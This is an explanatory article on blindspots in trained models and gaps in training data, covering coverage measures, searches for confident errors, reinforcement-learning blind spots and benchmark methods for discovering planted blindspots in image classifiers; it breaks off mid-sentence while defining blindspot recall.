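# Blindspots in trained models and gaps in training data

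## What a blindspot is and what a gap in training data is

A blindspot of a trained model is a group of inputs that a person can describe in words and on which the model does markedly worse than it does elsewhere. A gap in training data, or data gap, is a group of inputs with too few examples in the training data, or none. Data gaps often cause blindspots, as when a classifier fails on black cats because its training data contained none. But models also fail on inputs that are abundant in their training data, and do well on some inputs that the data lack. A repair that works for a blindspot caused by a data gap may therefore do nothing for one with another cause.

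### Training, testing and use

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. An image classifier, for example, contains many adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the classifier and shifts the numbers slightly each time to move the output towards the right label. These photographs are the training data. Developers estimate how well the classifier works by running it on test data, which are labelled photographs not used in training.

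The training set and the test set usually come from the same collection. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), which catalogues the points where machine learning projects go wrong, describes the usual procedure: developers sample a population, choose which features and labels to record, and split the dataset into one part for training and another for evaluation. People then use the model elsewhere, and the collected data may be a poor match for the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs where the model is used. If nobody took photographs at dusk, both sets lack them, and the test score doesn't measure how well the model handles them. This kind of omission from a test set is called a benchmark gap.

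In an invented example, a company builds a classifier that names road signs. It then photographs extra signs of every type for testing, enough to measure the classifier's accuracy on each type reliably.

| Kind of sign | Training photographs | Accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sign in daylight | 40,000 | 98% |
| Snow-covered sign | 6,000 | 61% |
| Sign at dusk | 0 | 97% |
| Hand-painted sign | 3 | 40% |

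Suppose 90% of the signs on the company's roads are clean and in daylight, 7% appear at dusk, 2.5% are under snow and 0.5% are hand-painted. Overall accuracy is then 96.7%, and nobody would suspect a problem with snow from that number alone. In a district where snow covers 30% of the signs and correspondingly fewer are clean, the same classifier's overall accuracy falls to 86.5%. The drop comes entirely from the change in the deployment distribution, since the classifier and its blindspot are the same.

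### Worse than what, and too few for what

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a coherent set of images on which the classifier does significantly worse than on the rest of the dataset, by whatever measure the tester has chosen. A random set of misclassified images has an accuracy of zero, but it is not a blindspot if the images share no common description.

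Whether a classifier has a blindspot also depends on the measure used and what the result is compared with. A classifier that calls every snow-covered sign a stop sign has perfect recall on snow-covered stop signs, because recall is the share of true cases that a model finds, but it gets every other snow-covered sign wrong. A score of 61% on snow-covered signs is poor compared with 98% on clean signs, but if people could read only 62% of the same photographs, the classifier would have no blindspot relative to people.

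A data gap needs a target distribution, a way of dividing inputs into groups, and a minimum count. The target is the population on which the model will be used: a dataset for Norwegian roads that contains no Japanese signs has no gap on that account. For the count, Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Bias in Data*, a survey that treats bias as a feature of the dataset whatever anyone later does with it, define the *coverage* of a query point $q$ by a dataset $D$ as the number of records in $D$ that represent it:

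$$cov(q, D) = |G(q) \cap D|$$

Here $G(q)$ is the group to which $q$ belongs, and the dataset covers $q$ if the number exceeds a threshold $k$. They cite rules of thumb of around 30 examples, or 20 to 50 for each minority group, but stress that the right threshold varies with the application. They also describe a stricter measure, the *representation rate*, which is based on the ratio between group sizes. In a dataset of 1,000 men and women, a required ratio of 0.8 means at least 445 women, while a coverage threshold of 100 requires only about 100. A group can therefore pass the coverage test and fail the ratio test. The 6,000 snow-covered signs pass any sensible minimum count, but there are only 15% as many of them as clean signs, so they would fail a required ratio of 0.8.

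Random sampling can still leave gaps in training data. In an illustration from Shahbazi and colleagues, pregnant patients make up 5% of the people a medical model will serve, so even a perfectly fair sample contains few of them.

The division into groups is the part most open to choice. Dusk is a gap in the road-sign data if "dusk" is its own group. If the company had collected 5,000 photographs at night and grouped dusk and night together as "poor light", the gap would disappear from the company's records without anyone taking a new picture. A fine enough division, with groups such as wet, hand-painted signs at dusk with stickers on them, leaves nearly every group empty. Some groups should be empty, and Shahbazi and colleagues want a person to rule out combinations such as pregnant men.

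### Four combinations and their remedies

The clean daylight signs have data and high accuracy, and need no repair. The other rows of the table are more instructive.

For the dusk signs, the dataset has a gap but the model has no blindspot. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that shows how this can happen. The experimenters sampled points from a picture of a cat, labelled each as inside or outside the cat's body, and trained several classifiers to sort new points. When they removed the training points around one ear, the classifiers drew the boundary straight across the hole and left out the ear. The classifiers mistook up to 54% of the cat points in that patch for background, against less than 5% overall. The experimenters then removed a different patch, far from the outline, and the classifiers' performance there differed from their overall performance by only about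 4%. The points near the ear had determined where the boundary ran, whereas the classifiers could infer the labels in the other patch from neighbouring points. This is a toy case in two dimensions, and the boundary is harder to see in a space of photographs. Still, a sign at dusk has the same shape and symbols as a sign at noon, so the daylight examples may well be enough to classify it. It makes sense to leave the training data alone and keep dusk signs in the test set permanently, since only the extra test photographs showed that the gap was harmless.

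The hand-painted signs have almost no data and low accuracy, which suggests collecting more. How much more is a question that Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, took up for groups of people, though their arithmetic carries over to signs. They split a model's expected error on a group into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that would remain for the best possible predictor, given the measurements available. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that comes from the typical prediction of the chosen sort of model differing from the best one. Variance is the error that arises because models trained on different samples disagree with that typical prediction, and a shortage of examples tends to inflate it. For large enough samples, they assume that error on a group falls with the number $n$ of training examples from it roughly as

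$$\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

and in their experiments curves of this form fitted well. More data shrinks the first term. It does not touch $\delta$, which consists of the noise and whatever bias persists with unlimited data. Developers can train on growing portions of the data they have, fit the curve, and estimate what further collection would buy. Three photographs are too few to fit anything, so the company would have to gather some hundreds of hand-painted signs before it could even make the estimate. Nor do three photographs and 40% accuracy prove that scarcity is to blame. Perhaps the painters were careless and nobody can read the signs. Adding examples and training again is the way to find out.

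Developers can fit the curve for the snow-covered signs at once. If it shows that error has levelled off near 39%, another 6,000 photographs of the same kind would be a waste of money. The developers can then use Chen and colleagues' decomposition to choose a different remedy. If noise is the main source of error, because snow hides the face of the sign, the remedy is to record something else, such as the sign's position on a map. Chen and colleagues propose looking for clusters of cases in which the model's error differs most between groups, and using those clusters to decide which new variables to record. If bias is the main source, the type of model is too rigid for the group and the developers should try another. The labels are also worth checking, because Plumb and colleagues deliberately gave models blindspots by training them on plentiful but mislabelled images.

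### Embeddings

The groups in the road-sign table were already named, but testers usually have a pile of inputs, some of which the model got wrong, and no list of the properties that might matter. An *embedding* gives them a way to tell which inputs are alike. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the list from a late layer, commonly the second to last, serves as a summary of the image. If two images have similar lists, the network treats them as similar. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where images of snow-covered signs might form a cluster, and a discovery method can look for clusters with many errors. Of the six methods whose designs Plumb and colleagues compare, three use numbers from the classifier under test, and another uses numbers from CLIP, a separate network trained to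 match pictures with captions. Both sources have drawbacks. A classifier that has learned to ignore a property may scatter the images that share it, so that they form no cluster, while an outside network may group images by properties unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an embedding rarely stands for anything a person could name, partly because networks appear to represent many more concepts than an embedding has numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network meant to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns the embedding into a much longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the embedding by adding up vectors from a learned dictionary, one for each nonzero entry, weighted by that entry's value. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the embedding accurately using only a few nonzero entries per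 input. With luck, each entry then corresponds to one concept, which people or another model can label by looking at the inputs that activate it. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 32,000 concepts on the embeddings of DINOv2, an image network that learned without labels. In language models, the concepts can be rather abstract. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) gives examples such as systems of etiquette across cultures and a user asking what the AI can do.

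Bohacek and colleagues report that ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn quite different dictionaries when training starts from different random numbers. They chose a variant that builds every dictionary vector as a weighted average of real data points, which makes the dictionary more stable. They also acknowledge that the analysis will miss any concept that DINOv2 or the autoencoder represents poorly.

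### One word, several meanings

Researchers have not agreed on what "blindspot" means. Plumb and colleagues use it for poor performance, whatever the cause. Bohacek and colleagues mainly use it for a concept that is in the training data but that an image generator omits or misrepresents. They borrowed the word from psychology, where it describes people who make biased decisions despite having seen evidence to the contrary. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use it for thin data. They measure the share of the deployment distribution that falls in states with fewer than a set number of samples, which is the same whichever model is trained. Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ESCAPE*, include a cause in their definition. Their "AI blindspots" arise when the training samples lack an important pattern, such as black cats, or contain a misleading one, such as dogs that appear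 against grass. They also treat "unknown unknowns" as a synonym, although other researchers reserve that phrase for a model's high-confidence errors. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), on multilingual language models, uses "blind spots" for the dialects and cultural references that disappear from a model's output when majority content dominates its training.

The three usages apply to different road signs. Plumb and colleagues would call the snow-covered and hand-painted signs blindspots. Pal and colleagues would use the term for the hand-painted signs and the signs at dusk, even though the classifier handles the dusk signs almost perfectly. Bohacek and colleagues wrote about generators, but their idea would fit the snow-covered signs best, because the training data included examples to learn from. A large blind-spot mass therefore does not by itself show a high failure rate, which can only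 be established by testing the model on the thinly covered states. "Gap" is ambiguous too, since *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* calls a model's weak concepts "model gaps".

### Data voids

The related term "data void" comes from the study of search engines. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined it, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applied it to search terms for which the available relevant data are "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, danah boyd later recalled that the two had been watching since 2016 as conspiracy theorists and supplement salesmen captured search terms that few people used. She added that Google preferred the term "information gap" because it did not want to use one coined by a Microsoft employee.

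One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas settlement of roughly 500 people. Searching for it returned little besides pages that weather and property services generate automatically for every town, so anyone with a website and modest skill could have reached the front page of results. Manipulators exploited a similar gap in November 2017, after a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another Texas town that hardly anyone had ever searched for. On Twitter and Reddit, they began linking the town and the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement. Within hours the claim had reached the front page of results and a Newsweek headline.

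Outsiders can fill a gap in a search index faster than a gap in a training corpus. A page published this morning can answer a query this afternoon, but a training corpus is fixed once training begins, so the page makes no difference to a model until developers next collect data and train. A search engine can only return pages that exist, and in boyd's account the engines of the time would return almost anything rather than indicate that they had too little. A trained model instead computes an answer from what it learned on other inputs, and that answer may be right, as it is for the signs at dusk.

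Golebiewski and boyd's term "data void" is also wider than "data gap". They count image searches for "CEO" as a void because nearly all of the dozens of pictures returned show white men. They still recommend the usual remedy of supplying good material where it is lacking, because if a search company only deletes the bad pages, new ones can take their place. A language model that searches the web before it answers may have nothing about the town in its training corpus, and it may also fetch pages that somebody planted.

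## Confident errors and simulator-trained agents: the first definitions

Classifiers usually give each label they output a confidence score between 0 and 1, and developers often use it to decide which predictions a person should check. In an example from Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, a person checks whether a photo shows a cat when the model's confidence is low, but nobody checks the photos it labels with high confidence. Early work on blindspots concentrated on the high-confidence errors that this kind of check misses.

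In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost divided the inputs a model gets wrong into *known unknowns*, where the model has low confidence, and *unknown unknowns*, where it has high confidence. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) describes the game that Attenberg and his colleagues used to find unknown unknowns. Players submitted web pages meant to fool a hate-speech classifier and earned money for finding confident mistakes across a variety of web addresses.

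The players had to do all the searching. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, handed that part to an algorithm, which picks the inputs and asks a person only for the correct label. (Later methods dispense with the person and search test images that already have labels.)

### The white dog

In Lakkaraju and colleagues' example, a classifier sorts pictures of cats and dogs. All the dogs in its training data are black, and all the cats are white or brown. The classifier also has access to the shape of the nose, the whiskers and the eyes, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so it may learn to use only colour. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

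The confidence score doesn't help here because it comes from the same learned rule as the label. Every white animal in the training data was a cat, so a white dog gets as high a score for "cat" as a white cat does. If a developer had a person check the least confident predictions, that person would see animals of in-between colours but never the white dogs.

Lakkaraju and colleagues needed two assumptions to do better. The first was that errors caused by biased training data cluster, as the white dogs do, so finding one helps to find others. The second was that the available features can describe the clusters even though the classifier ignored those features. They note that no algorithm could beat a blind search without the second assumption.

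### Dividing the inputs and choosing what to ask

The method treats the classifier as a black box that returns a label and a confidence score. The user names a critical class, where false positives are harmful, and the method searches among all test inputs that the classifier put in that class with confidence above 0.65.

In the first step, an algorithm divides these inputs into groups, each with a description such as "contains this word and lacks that one". It favours groups that have brief descriptions and whose members have similar features and confidence scores, distinct from those of other groups. It picks descriptions one at a time, choosing ones that cover many inputs not yet covered, until every input belongs to a group.

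The second step treats the groups as a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a gambler must work out which machine pays best while playing them. Playing a group means drawing an input from it at random and asking a person for the true label. The payoff is

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[x \text{ is misclassified}] - \gamma \, cost(x)$$

where $\gamma$ was 0.2 in the experiments. For images every label cost 1, so an error found was worth 0.8 and a wasted question lost 0.2. The algorithm asks about one input from each group, and from then on plays the group with the highest sum of two numbers, its average payoff so far and a bonus that is larger for groups it has seldom tried.

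Ordinary bandit rules assume that a machine's odds stay the same, but here each question removes an input from its group, and that input may be one of the group's last errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore gave old results less weight. The weight is the number of inputs left in the group now divided by the number left when the result came in. If 80 inputs remained then and 40 remain now, the old result gets a weight of one half.

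### What the search found

They tested the method on four datasets. The first two each had 10,000 sentences about films, labelled in one as positive or negative and in the other as subjective or not. The experimenters removed subgroups from the training half of each. For the third, they trained on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. The fourth had 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and non-black cats in the training data.

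The errors were concentrated in some groups more than chance would explain. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the errors' distribution over the groups, which is low when a few groups hold most of the errors. It was 32–37% lower than when they shuffled the inputs among groups of the same sizes. Their bandit rule also lost the least reward, relative to always choosing the best group, on three of the four datasets. On the Amazon reviews, an existing rule did slightly better. In one run on the pictures, three of the groups were white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The algorithm seldom requested labels for the white cats, which the training data had included, and kept requesting them for the chihuahuas until none were left.

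On the pictures, the whole method also beat two strategies that in effect look for data gaps. Unlike the bandit, these strategies had access to the training data, and they picked the images farthest from it. Distance between lists of image patches is a crude measure, but even by a better one, a white dog isn't very far from the training data, because it has the shape of the black dogs and the colour of the white cats.

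Maurer and Bennette objected to the 0.65 threshold. If a classifier reports a confidence of 0.65, it ought to be wrong 35% of the time, and someone who finds those errors has learned only that the score is accurate. They proposed to look for *overconfidence*, where errors are more frequent than the scores imply, and measured it with a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{x}(1 - c_x)}$$

Here $c_x$ is the confidence on each queried input $x$, so the denominator is the expected number of errors. If 100 queries at a confidence of 0.8 turn up 30 errors instead of the expected 20, the ratio is 1.5.

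The bandit looks less impressive on this measure. Maurer and Bennette compared it with three other searches, including one of their own that gives more credit for errors at high confidence and spreads its queries out. All four did about equally well on the two film datasets. On cat and dog pictures, this time with black cats missing from training, their own search had a median ratio 1.6 times that of the bandit, and the bandit did no better than querying the least confident predictions above the threshold. Their search's win is not very surprising, since they designed it to find overconfidence. The bandit's tie with the simplest strategy counts more against it. The results also qualify the argument about confidence scores, because most of the overconfidence in the film data lay just above the threshold, where a search guided by low confidence will find it.

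### An agent that cannot see ambulances

Two members of the 2016 team, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then worked with MIT researchers on a different sort of model. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied *reinforcement learning* agents, which learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. Developers often train such agents in a simulator, because mistakes there do little harm. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent can represent.

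MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, a general-audience account of the work, gives the example of a driverless car without the sensors to tell an ambulance with flashing lights from a large white car. The driverless car should pull over for the ambulance and keep driving beside the white car. But the agent represents both situations as one state, so its policy can assign them only one action.

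Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind-spot state accordingly. Let $\pi_{sim}$ be the policy learned in the simulator, and let $A(s, a)$ equal 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in state $s$ and 0 if it is acceptable. A simulated state $s_{sim}$ is a blind spot if, among the real states that map to it,

$$\exists\, s_{real} \text{ such that } A(s_{real}, \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})) = 1$$

Under the worst-case rule, a single bad case makes a state a blindspot. If one large white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, the car acts correctly 99.9% of the time in that state, so it would hardly have a blindspot by Plumb and colleagues' definition, which compares error rates. The worst-case rule makes sense for driving, where one error may be fatal, but it also makes the set of blindspots depend on how strictly the judge defines acceptable behavior.

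### Combining contradictory feedback

The agent can't find these states without help, so a person who sees the real situation gives feedback. Because the agent represents many real situations as the same state, it receives contradictory labels for that state. In an example from MIT CSAIL, a car acted correctly nine times out of ten in one state, so a majority vote would label that state safe.

The strength of a label as evidence depends on how the person gave it. If the person judged the agent's own action, one "unacceptable" label is enough to establish a blind spot, but even a hundred "acceptable" labels can't rule one out, because the ambulance may not have come by yet. If the person drives while the agent compares its intended actions with the person's, even a disagreement is weak evidence of a blind spot, because both actions may be acceptable.

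Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined the labels with the 1979 Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates how reliable observers are when nobody knows the right answers. The algorithm first averages each state's labels to estimate whether it is a blind spot. It then uses these estimates to calculate how common blind spots are and how often each kind of state receives each label. It revises the estimates using these rates, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. A second model, trained on the final estimates, predicts which of the remaining states are blind spots. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size.

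The tests used two video games and a simulated person. In Catcher, a paddle moves under falling fruit. In the version that stood for the real world, some of the fruit was bad and the agent lost 100 points if the paddle was under it, but the agent perceived only positions. In FlappyBird, the agent had to fly a bird low near copper pipes but could not perceive what a pipe was made of. The table gives results for a lenient judge. The Catcher score is F1 on states that the feedback did not include. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. In FlappyBird, the agent asked for help whenever the model predicted a blind spot.

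| Feedback | Catcher, F1 | FlappyBird, reward | FlappyBird, how often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.70 | – | – |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.83 | – | – |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, disagreements then judged | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| None, agent never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
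| None, agent always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Feedback on random states gives the best predictions, but it is impractical to collect for tasks like driving, where a person can't be placed in random traffic situations. Among the realistic kinds of feedback, corrections did best. Demonstrations left a gap in Catcher because the expert keeps well away from bad fruit, so the data contain few of the dangerous states near it. Having a person review the disagreements afterwards removed false alarms but made the agent perform worse. The agent learned that states far from the fruit were safe, then moved closer and reached states for which it had no feedback. In FlappyBird, an agent trained on this reviewed feedback did worse than one that never asked for help. Even with corrections, the reward stayed far below that of an agent that always asks.

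### Missing examples and missing features

The white dog and ambulance errors need different fixes. The cat-and-dog classifier had access to noses and whiskers, and training on pictures of white dogs could teach it to use them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' agent has no feature that separates an ambulance from a large white car, so more simulator training can only teach it which single action is best on average for the merged state. If it retrains on the ambulance it missed, it may start pulling over for every large white car. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the error is noise, and fixing it requires a new measurement, such as a sensor that detects the lights or siren. Until then, the agent could ask a person.

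Adding a siren detector to the car may not be enough. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' simulator had no emergency vehicles, so the car would still have no examples to learn from, and its developers would face an ordinary data gap.

*Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) deals with classifiers whose features are too poor to reveal that a class exists. It argues that looking for confident errors is intractable in this case, unless someone can give exact labels from the same poor features. Its method therefore treats confident predictions as reliable, uses poor overall performance as the warning sign, and responds by collecting new features. This is a large concession, because Lakkaraju and colleagues were looking for confident errors.

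Recent results on language models similarly show that confidence becomes a worse guide to errors when the input lacks information the model needs. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests models on questions that depend on the meaning of a term, without supplying the definition. It scores each signal of doubt by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 456 invented questions, stated confidence scored 0.617 and disagreement among ten repeated answers scored 0.616. When the questions gave a common word a new meaning, stated confidence fell to 0.463. A second system, Jev, scored between 0.636 and 0.660 on three sets of questions, and its confidence flagged errors well once it had the definition.

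### Repairing text classifiers with written examples

When missing examples cause a model's errors, someone has to supply them, preferably without having to find every error first. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* helps people search for errors by approximating a model's confident predictions with readable rules and challenging crowd workers to contradict those rules. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) also tried to correct the errors. They showed a confident error to a person or to the language model GPT-3.5 and asked for one hypothesis about its cause and another about a different way the classifier might fail. A person or GPT-3.5 then wrote new labelled examples to fit each hypothesis, and the classifier was retrained with these examples added. The additions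 came to 2% of the training data.

The classifiers were BERT, with 110 million parameters, and Llama 2, with 7 billion. The three tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and an inference task built from questions and passages. Examples written by GPT-3.5 cut the number of confident errors by 22.37% on average, and examples written by people cut it by 15.78%. Adding the same number of the errors themselves, with corrected labels, cut it by 11.10% for BERT and 7.08% for Llama 2. People did better than GPT-3.5 on the sentence comparison task. One noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference. But several misunderstood the inference task, and in one test their examples raised the number of errors by 5.46%. The 168 participants cost $1,072, compared with $46 for GPT-3.5.

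These counts need careful interpretation because they come from text that the experimenters altered with programs that swap words or letters to fool a classifier. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within one percentage point of its earlier level, so the repair did not noticeably reduce ordinary mistakes. It was also impossible to tell which of the errors were due to a data gap.

In a smaller experiment, Lippmann and colleagues created the gaps themselves. They removed film reviews that contained words from a list of positive terms, a list of negative terms, or a mixture of the two, and trained a simpler network from scratch on the remaining reviews. As a control, they removed reviews at random to leave a similar number, about 2,500 of the original 25,000.

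| Reviews removed from training | Confident errors before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,725 | 784 |
| At random | 3,785 | 2,593 |
| With positive terms | 4,607 | 1,201 |
| With negative terms | 4,394 | 845 |
| With either, from a mixed list | 9,231 | 2,331 |

Most of the rise in errors after removing reviews with positive terms came from having less data of any kind, since random removal, the control, accounts for about 2,060 of the 2,882 additional errors. Removing reviews with terms from the mixed list caused far more errors than the loss of data can explain. Repair worked best where there was a specific gap to fill, with reductions of 74–81%, compared with 31% for the control. But the researchers wrote the hypotheses themselves, knowing which words they had removed, so the experiment supports the idea that targeted examples fill a known gap but doesn't show how well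 a person or GPT-3.5 would have guessed the gap from the errors.

### Errors on familiar inputs

Neither early definition fits the snow-covered road signs very well, since the invented classifier had plenty of them to learn from. If it misclassifies them with a confidence of 0.5, they are known unknowns and fall outside Lakkaraju and colleagues' search. At a confidence of 0.9, the same errors are unknown unknowns, because that definition requires only high confidence and an error. The search might well find them, since they cluster and snow is easy to describe. But Lakkaraju and colleagues set out to find errors caused by biased training data, and a developer who assumes that cause will collect more photographs of snow-covered signs. Maurer and Bennette list other causes of confident errors, including a type of model too limited for the task.

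Ramakrishnan and colleagues' formula would also count as a blind spot a state the agent saw thousands of times, perceived correctly, and still handled badly. Their set-up excludes such cases because they assume the agent has learned the best policy for the simulator.

Three members of that team took up the omission in a later paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021). It reserves "blind spot" for a feature that a person or program can't perceive, and calls errors made despite a correct view of the situation "execution noise". An observer who knows the full situation and the best actions watches the behaviour, then calculates which combination of hidden features and noise would best explain it. In one test, people cooked from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their actions were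 errors, but only 7 of those 24 percentage points came from confusing salt with sugar. The method identified exactly the two hidden ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess.

When the researchers fixed the noise at 1%, the method attributed ordinary forgetfulness to extra features that the cooks supposedly could not see. Allowing for noise corrected this, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that the noise category includes carelessness, too little training and a mistaken model of the world. A cook who can see every label, has made the dish a hundred times and always leaves out the same ingredient would count as noisy.

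## Planted blindspots in image classifiers

Plumb and colleagues' definition of a blindspot covers errors on familiar inputs, because it refers only to how well the classifier performs. In symbols, for a classifier $f$ and a set of labelled images $D$, it requires a coherent set $\Psi \subset D$ for which

$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi)$$

where $p$ is a measure of performance such as recall and $D \setminus \Psi$ contains the remaining images. A blindspot discovery method receives only $f$ and $D$, and returns a ranked list of groups that may be blindspots. It has no notes on what the images show apart from their labels, and no person to question, as the bandit search had. The classifier's confidence does not enter the definition either, so the errors may or may not be unknown unknowns. Many researchers call the same task *slice discovery*, where a slice is a subset of the data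 whose members share a property that a person can name.

Nobody knows all of an ordinary classifier's blindspots, so a tester can't score the list that a blindspot-finding method produces for it. Plumb and colleagues therefore trained classifiers with blindspots they had chosen. While looking for a reliable way to do this, they tried leaving whole groups of images out of the training data, which directly tested whether a data gap produces a blindspot.

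### Why coherence is hard to measure

If a group did not have to be coherent, a method could return every misclassified image as one group, which would not help the developer decide which images to collect or which labels to check.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines coherent groups using labels already attached to the images. CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of faces, records 40 attributes for each photograph. A group such as "people wearing glasses" is therefore coherent from the start, and a method succeeds if enough of the images it returns have that attribute. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limits the test to recorded attributes. If a classifier fails on faces behind car windows but the windows aren't labelled, a method that finds the group gets no credit.

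Their own measure needs no notes. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and count the links that stay inside a group $\hat{S}$:

$$MC(\hat{S}) = \frac{1}{|\hat{S}|} \sum_{i,j \in \hat{S}} q_{ij}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. A group's *manifold compactness* is 6 if, on average, six of each image's ten nearest neighbours are in the same group. On CelebA, compactness rose every time Yu and colleagues narrowed a group, for example from all men to blond men. Variance, a more obvious measure of spread, sometimes rose when it should have fallen. But compactness depends on the embedding, and people may be unable to name what the images in a compact group have in common.

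### From images to ranked groups

Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, works on one class at a time, such as all the test images that contain a square. Because these images all contain the object, every error is a miss, and low confidence in the class means the classifier missed the object or nearly did.

PlaneSpot takes the classifier's embedding of each image from the second-to-last layer and uses the program scvis to reduce each embedding from hundreds of numbers to two coordinates. It rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1, then adds the classifier's confidence, multiplied by a small weight, as a third. Images then lie close together if their embeddings are similar and the classifier's confidence is about the same for each.

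Next, PlaneSpot fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds and estimates the centre and spread of each. It chooses the number of clouds using a standard score that penalises extra ones. Finally, PlaneSpot ranks the resulting clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 100 images with 40 errors scores 16, so it ranks above a cluster of 20 images with 15 errors, which scores 11.25.

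Spotlight, from d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, also uses the classifier's own embedding but keeps all its dimensions. It looks for one round region where the average loss is high, loss being a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. An image with embedding $x_i$ and loss $\ell_i$ gets a weight $k_i$ that falls from 1 at the centre $\mu$ of the region to 0 at its edge, and Spotlight adjusts the centre and the width, which $\tau$ controls, to solve

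$$\max_{\mu,\tau} \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \geq S, \qquad k_i = \max(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2, 0)$$

The minimum total weight $S$ stops the region from shrinking to the single image with the highest loss. To find a second region, Spotlight lowers the losses of the images in the first region and searches again.

Domino embeds images with CLIP and compresses each embedding to 128 numbers. Its mixture model gives each cluster a typical position, a typical true label and a typical prediction, so one cluster might hold pictures of empty sky that the classifier labels "bird". Because CLIP places text in the same space as images, Domino can also search thousands of phrases for the one nearest a cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that this phrase was the planted group's name or a synonym for it in 35–41% of their tests on natural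 images, depending on the kind of blindspot.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi, Kamar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow. Barlow uses features from a separate network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people find such features easier to interpret. A decision tree then splits the images by whether one feature after another exceeds a threshold, and each branch ends in a candidate group. Barlow ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by the group's share of all errors, which gives the same order as PlaneSpot's rule.

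### SpotCheck and its scores

Plumb and colleagues tested all four methods with SpotCheck, a program that draws squares, rectangles, circles and text. Each object is small or normal-sized, blue or orange, and solid or striped, and the background is white or grey and plain or speckled. The classifier predicts whether a picture contains a square. A planted blindspot is a set of pictures that share five to seven properties, such as those with a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. In the training data, every picture in the blindspot has the wrong label and every other picture has the right one. All the test labels are correct.

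One study trained a ResNet-18 network on each of 100 configurations with one to three blindspots. Accuracy was about 99% outside the blindspots and close to zero inside them, so the list of true blindspots was complete.

The blindspots also had to have only one reasonable description. Suppose the experimenters plant two blindspots by mislabelling all pictures with a circle and all pictures with text but no circle. Choosing "text" and "circle but no text" instead would mislabel the same pictures. A method that returned this second pair would score zero despite describing the classifier perfectly. Plumb and colleagues prevented this by making any two blindspots differ in the values of at least two shared properties.

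To compare a returned cluster $C$ with a true blindspot $\Psi$, they first calculate *blindspot precision*, the share of the cluster that lies in the blindspot:

$$\text{precision}(C) = \frac{|C \cap \Psi|}{|C|}$$

The cluster belongs to the blindspot if this is at least $\lambda_p$, which was 0.8 for the synthetic pictures. *Blindspot recall* is the share of the blindspot found by all the clusters that belong to it, taken together:

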